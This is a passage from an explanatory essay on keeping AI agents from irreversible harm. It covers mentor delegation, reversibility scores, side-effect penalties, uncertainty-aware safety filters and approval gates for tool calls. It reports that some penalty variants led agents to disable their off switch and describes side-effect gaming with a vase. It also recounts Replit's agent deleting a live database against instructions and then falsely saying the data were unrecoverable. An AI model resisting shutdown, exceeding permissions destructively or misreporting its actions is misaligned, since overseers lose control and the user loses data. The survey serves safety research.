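Kosoy assumes finitely many states, actions and hypotheses, one of which is true. The adviser must avoid every trap and must take the best long-term action with at least some minimum probability in every state. Over a planning horizon of H steps, regret is then of order H^(3/4) and the number of delegations is of order H^(1/4), which for 10,000 steps gives 1,000 and 10. But the regret bound also contains a factor of N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses, and this factor is 1,000 for 100 hypotheses. Even if every other constant were 1, the agent would need a horizon of 10¹⁶ steps before the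 theorem guaranteed a loss of at most a tenth of the total reward, though it may do far better in practice.

In both of the following results, the agent needs a mentor at the outset. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, an agent with a mentor either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. The agent can avoid both outcomes if the mentor's policy comes from a family that an agent could learn where mistakes do no lasting harm. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extended this exception to agents that also have to earn reward, in environments with infinitely many states and no resets. Their agent asks for help when its state is unlike any it knows, and otherwise relies on what it learned in similar states. Over time, its rate of asking and its average loss compared with the mentor both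 shrink to zero.

In theory, this is again slow. If it takes n numbers to describe a state, the bound on the average loss after T steps shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+2)). With n = 10, cutting the bound to a tenth takes 10²² times as many steps. The agent also needs a measure of similarity that captures the differences that matter. A picture of a Sokoban box stuck in a corner differs only slightly from one of a box a square away, so an agent that compared pixels would wrongly apply what it learned about one to the other.

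Cohen and colleagues have the agent learn from what a mentor does, rather than act freely while the mentor vetoes dangerous actions. They accept that a veto would be better if the mentor could always recognise danger. But a pilot may never perform some fatal sequence of control movements just because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and might not recognise it as fatal when a machine began it. Learning from what the pilot does avoids relying on that recognition.

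### Which way events run

Practical methods drop the guarantees and try to learn warning signs. In *There Is No Turning Back* (2021), Nathan Grinsztajn and colleagues start from the observation that irreversible events always occur in the same order. For example, a broken glass never becomes whole again. They trained a network to tell which of two moments from an agent's experience came first. This needs no labels because the recording already shows the order.

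If the network can't tell, the agent probably moves between the two states in both directions. If it is certain, something irreversible may lie between them. Write ψ(s′, s) for the probability that s′ comes after s when both occur in an episode. *Learning to Undo* (2025), a follow-up, gives the score for an action a in state s as the average over its possible results:

φ(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) ψ(s′, s), summed over the next states s′.

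A score near 0.5 suggests that the agent can undo the action, and a score near 1 suggests that it can't. Pushing a Sokoban box into a bare corner should score 1, since the box never leaves the corner once it is there.

In simple tasks, avoiding actions with high scores was enough for an agent to keep a pole balanced on a moving cart and to cross a garden without trampling the grass, even with no reward for either. The method also helped a standard learner in Sokoban.

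But the order of events may reflect the agent's habits. A robot that always puts cups into a cupboard and never takes them out will wrongly learn that storing a cup cannot be undone, which makes it too cautious. Averaging over results can cause a worse error. Suppose lifting a glass breaks it 1% of the time, and the robot can otherwise put it back. The score is 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.505, almost the same as the 0.5 for a harmless action, so the average hides the breakages even though they are in the data.

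*Learning to Undo* measures reversibility more directly, by how often the agent returns to its earlier state within a set number of steps. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) uses a learned classifier of reversibility to decide when an agent should ask a person for help. This is useful when a person can undo what the agent can't, for example by picking up a fallen robot.

All these methods learn from irreversible events that have already happened, so in practice they train in environments that can be restarted. Agima, the agent that draws its plans, likewise learned about deadlocked Sokoban puzzles from examples found by a search program. The agent then has to generalise from practice puzzles to situations where the loss is real.

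### Penalties for lost options

An agent could also pay a price for closing off options, whether or not anyone has told it which of them matter. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the task reward at each step. The agent compares its present state s with a baseline state b, such as the state that would have resulted if it had done nothing. If R(x; y) measures how easily the agent can get from x to y, the penalty is proportional to

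d = (1/|S|) Σ_y max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0),

the average loss of reachability over all |S| states.

"Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability" tests its penalty in a small puzzle much like Sokoban, where a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck, and a slightly longer one pushes it to the side, where the agent can still move it. A simpler penalty depends only on whether the agent can return exactly to the baseline state. The agent can't do this on either route, because even if it pushes the box back from the side, it ends up on the wrong side of the box. Both routes therefore get the maximum penalty, and the agent takes the short one. The relative reachability penalty grows with the number of states the agent can no longer reach. It is larger for the corner, so the agent takes the longer route.

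The choice of baseline can make an agent behave strangely. In a sushi restaurant, an agent whose baseline was the starting state took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer eating it, since eating is irreversible. Changing the baseline to what would have happened if the agent had never acted fixed this but caused a different problem. An agent rewarded for saving a vase from the end of a belt collected the reward and then put the vase back on, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. To avoid both problems, Krakovna and colleagues compare each action with doing nothing at that step only, and then project the delayed effects of each choice.

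When the baseline was the agent having done nothing from the start, versions that penalised only lost options led the agent to disable its off switch. Versions that penalised any change in its options did not, but they can discourage useful changes.

The formula also has the weakness of counting all unreachable states equally. Suppose an agent can break any of 100 vases but mend none. Breaking one vase makes half of all the combinations of whole and broken vases unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking all 100 gives a penalty of almost 1. The first vase therefore adds about as much to the penalty as the other 99 together, although their owner would probably mind losing the 99 much more. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people value them, but this brings back some of the instruction that the penalty was meant to replace.

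Their agents had a perfect model of what would follow from doing nothing. A learned world model would have to predict this, and inaction may be rare in the logs it learns from. Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. For a car on a winding road, it soon leads to a crash, so spilling coffee in the car carries no penalty by comparison. The agents also practised for 10,000 episodes, with a fresh start each time. The exact calculation compares every pair of states, which is impossible outside small grids.

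### Treating the unfamiliar as unsafe

Robotics researchers have built safety filters that check a proposed action in a learned world model and replace it if it leads to trouble. A classifier ℓ(z) gives a positive number if the latent state z looks safe and a negative one if it looks like a failure. Leaving out a discount factor, the filter then computes

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max_a V(z′) },

where z′ is the state that the model predicts after action a. V(z) is the worst moment on the best course still open. If it is negative, the robot will fail whatever it does, so the filter has to step in while V is still positive.

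All of this happens in predicted futures, which can be wrong. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on images of a simulated car that had never entered one of two forbidden areas. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove into that area, the car jumped to a safe place outside it. The prediction had replaced the failure with a familiar outcome, so a safety filter that relied on it would let the car go ahead.

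UNISafe trains several networks to predict the next latent state. If their predictions disagree by more than chance variation would explain, the filter treats the transition as a failure. It judges the transition rather than the predicted state because the imagined car ends up in a state that looks normal. In a test with no failures in the training data, this approach recognised 95% of the unsafe states, compared with 56% for a method that judged only whether the predicted state looked familiar.

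In a harder simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The results over 1,000 starting positions were as follows.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Unfamiliar steps only, trained on successes | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| Known failures and unfamiliar steps (UNISafe) | 72% | 20% | 8% |
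| The same, but counting chance variation as unfamiliar | 54% | 18% | 28% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate, but one attempt in five still failed. Its caution also left some attempts unfinished, and the last row shows that many more go unfinished when a filter doesn't separate gaps in the model's knowledge from ordinary randomness. In a Jenga test with a real robot arm, the filter reduced the number of collapses when Seo and colleagues replayed 50 action sequences that had previously toppled a tower. The training data included 90 failures, which were acceptable in the laboratory because a Jenga tower can be rebuilt.

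The researchers set the threshold for "unfamiliar" using recordings they held back from training. This limits how often the filter raises false alarms in familiar situations, but not how often it misses hazards. In the test with the car, setting the threshold slightly too high cut the share of unsafe states the filter recognised from 95% to 43%. The networks can also agree and still be wrong, in which case the bad branch is present but misjudged.

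*When World Models Lie* (2026) compares each predicted latent state with the one inferred from the next camera image. If recent predictions were wrong, the safety filter becomes more cautious and plans for the worst state within the range of those errors. This should help when ordinary steps reveal that the model is unreliable, but not when the model is accurate right up to the one step that matters, because the filter then has no earlier errors to adjust to. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) examines what happens when a safe state and an unsafe one share the same latent state. The filter has to treat them alike, so whatever its threshold, it either blocks a safe action or allows a dangerous one.

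### Sensing, waiting or a backup plan

*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, September 2026) proposes that an agent with unresolved critical uncertainty before an irreversible action should sense more, wait or use a backup plan. In the paper's main example, a self-driving car is preparing to turn left across traffic, and a parked vehicle or other obstacle may be hiding a pedestrian. The crossing is most likely empty, but the car should decide whether to accelerate based on the less likely future, in which a pedestrian is there. It can creep forward to see more, wait, or give up the turn.

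One possible test of whether a credible branch deserves computing time is to add or remove it while keeping the task and candidate actions fixed. The branch matters if this changes the ranking of the actions or the evidence needed before acting. In the archive example, the branch in which somebody needs the archive matters at a probability of 10% but not at 1%, where deleting immediately is best with or without that branch.

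Waiting can be valuable because it keeps options open, but it isn't always safe. Ma and colleagues note that a car that keeps hesitating can cause deadlock or make other drivers less predictable. A humanoid robot carrying a load may have to shift its weight before it can wait.

The proposal is a research direction that has not yet been tested in experiments. Its hardest problem is the same as UNISafe's, since uncertainty can prompt caution only if the agent detects it. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that better-calibrated probabilities won't reveal a hazard the model cannot represent. They want the system to monitor whether its assumptions still hold, which is sensible, but it can monitor only the assumptions someone has identified.

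### Software agents

A language model has an advantage over a robot because it has read about the consequences of other people's mistakes. It can know that its user will be charged for an order without placing one. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024) introduced WebDreamer, which uses this kind of knowledge. An agent that searches by clicking and going back can't safely explore a shop's website, because going back doesn't undo submitting an order, creating an account or changing a privacy setting. WebDreamer instead has a language model predict the result of each candidate action, and scores those predictions before acting.

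Several systems have extended the idea. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) uses the language model's knowledge of how pages change to help propose actions as well as judge them. It also describes R-WoM, a system that looks up documents during the simulation because a language model's information about a website can be made up or out of date. *MCP-Cosmos* (2026) applies simulation to agents that call software tools. The agent writes a tool call, gets a simulated reply, revises its plan, and repeats until it has a plan worth carrying out.

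The greater risk for these agents is that the simulation gets a detail wrong, since it seldom omits the bad outcome entirely. A model may predict a confirmation page after "Submit" when the site charges the card immediately. MCP-Cosmos simulates a call that lists networks. Simulating this call is harmless, but if a later step deletes a network from the list, the agent should first make the real call. Reading a list usually changes nothing, so the agent can check its prediction against the real list before doing anything it can't undo.

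Simulation is also useless if the agent doesn't run it or ignores the result. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of a project that Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was building with it. By Lemkin's public account, he had told the agent to make no changes without permission. The agent then told him that the data could not be restored, but he tried Replit's rollback function and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones.

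The agent had an instruction, supposedly the safest of the three sources of knowledge, and it could almost certainly predict what deleting a database would do, since any capable language model can. So it either misjudged the situation, perhaps by mistaking what the database contained, or never used its prediction before running the command. The agent wrote afterwards that it had panicked, but such explanations can be as unreliable as Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it adds numbers. To find out whether the agent used its prediction, engineers would have to restore a copy of the system to the moment before the command, change what the agent predicts, and see whether it still deletes the data.

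Its claim that the data were permanently lost was a separate error, about reversibility. Whether the same command can be undone varies between systems, depending on whether somebody has kept a backup. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) accounts for this in a safeguard for agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to tools. A classifier puts each proposed call into one of five classes, R0 to R4, according to what the people running the system have declared about recovery. By default, a gate asks for approval before any call in classes R2 to R4. The gate doesn't depend on the agent's forecast, so it can stop a call whose consequences the agent misjudged or never considered.

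The declarations can also be wrong. Restoring a saved copy of a file undoes the agent's edit, but it can erase a colleague's later work. Reopening a closed browser tab may restore text typed into a plain text box but lose text typed into a more elaborate editor in the same browser. *Can You Undo It?* therefore includes controlled recovery attempts to test whether the declared ways of undoing an action work, whereas Lemkin tried recovery on his live database after the agent had deleted it.
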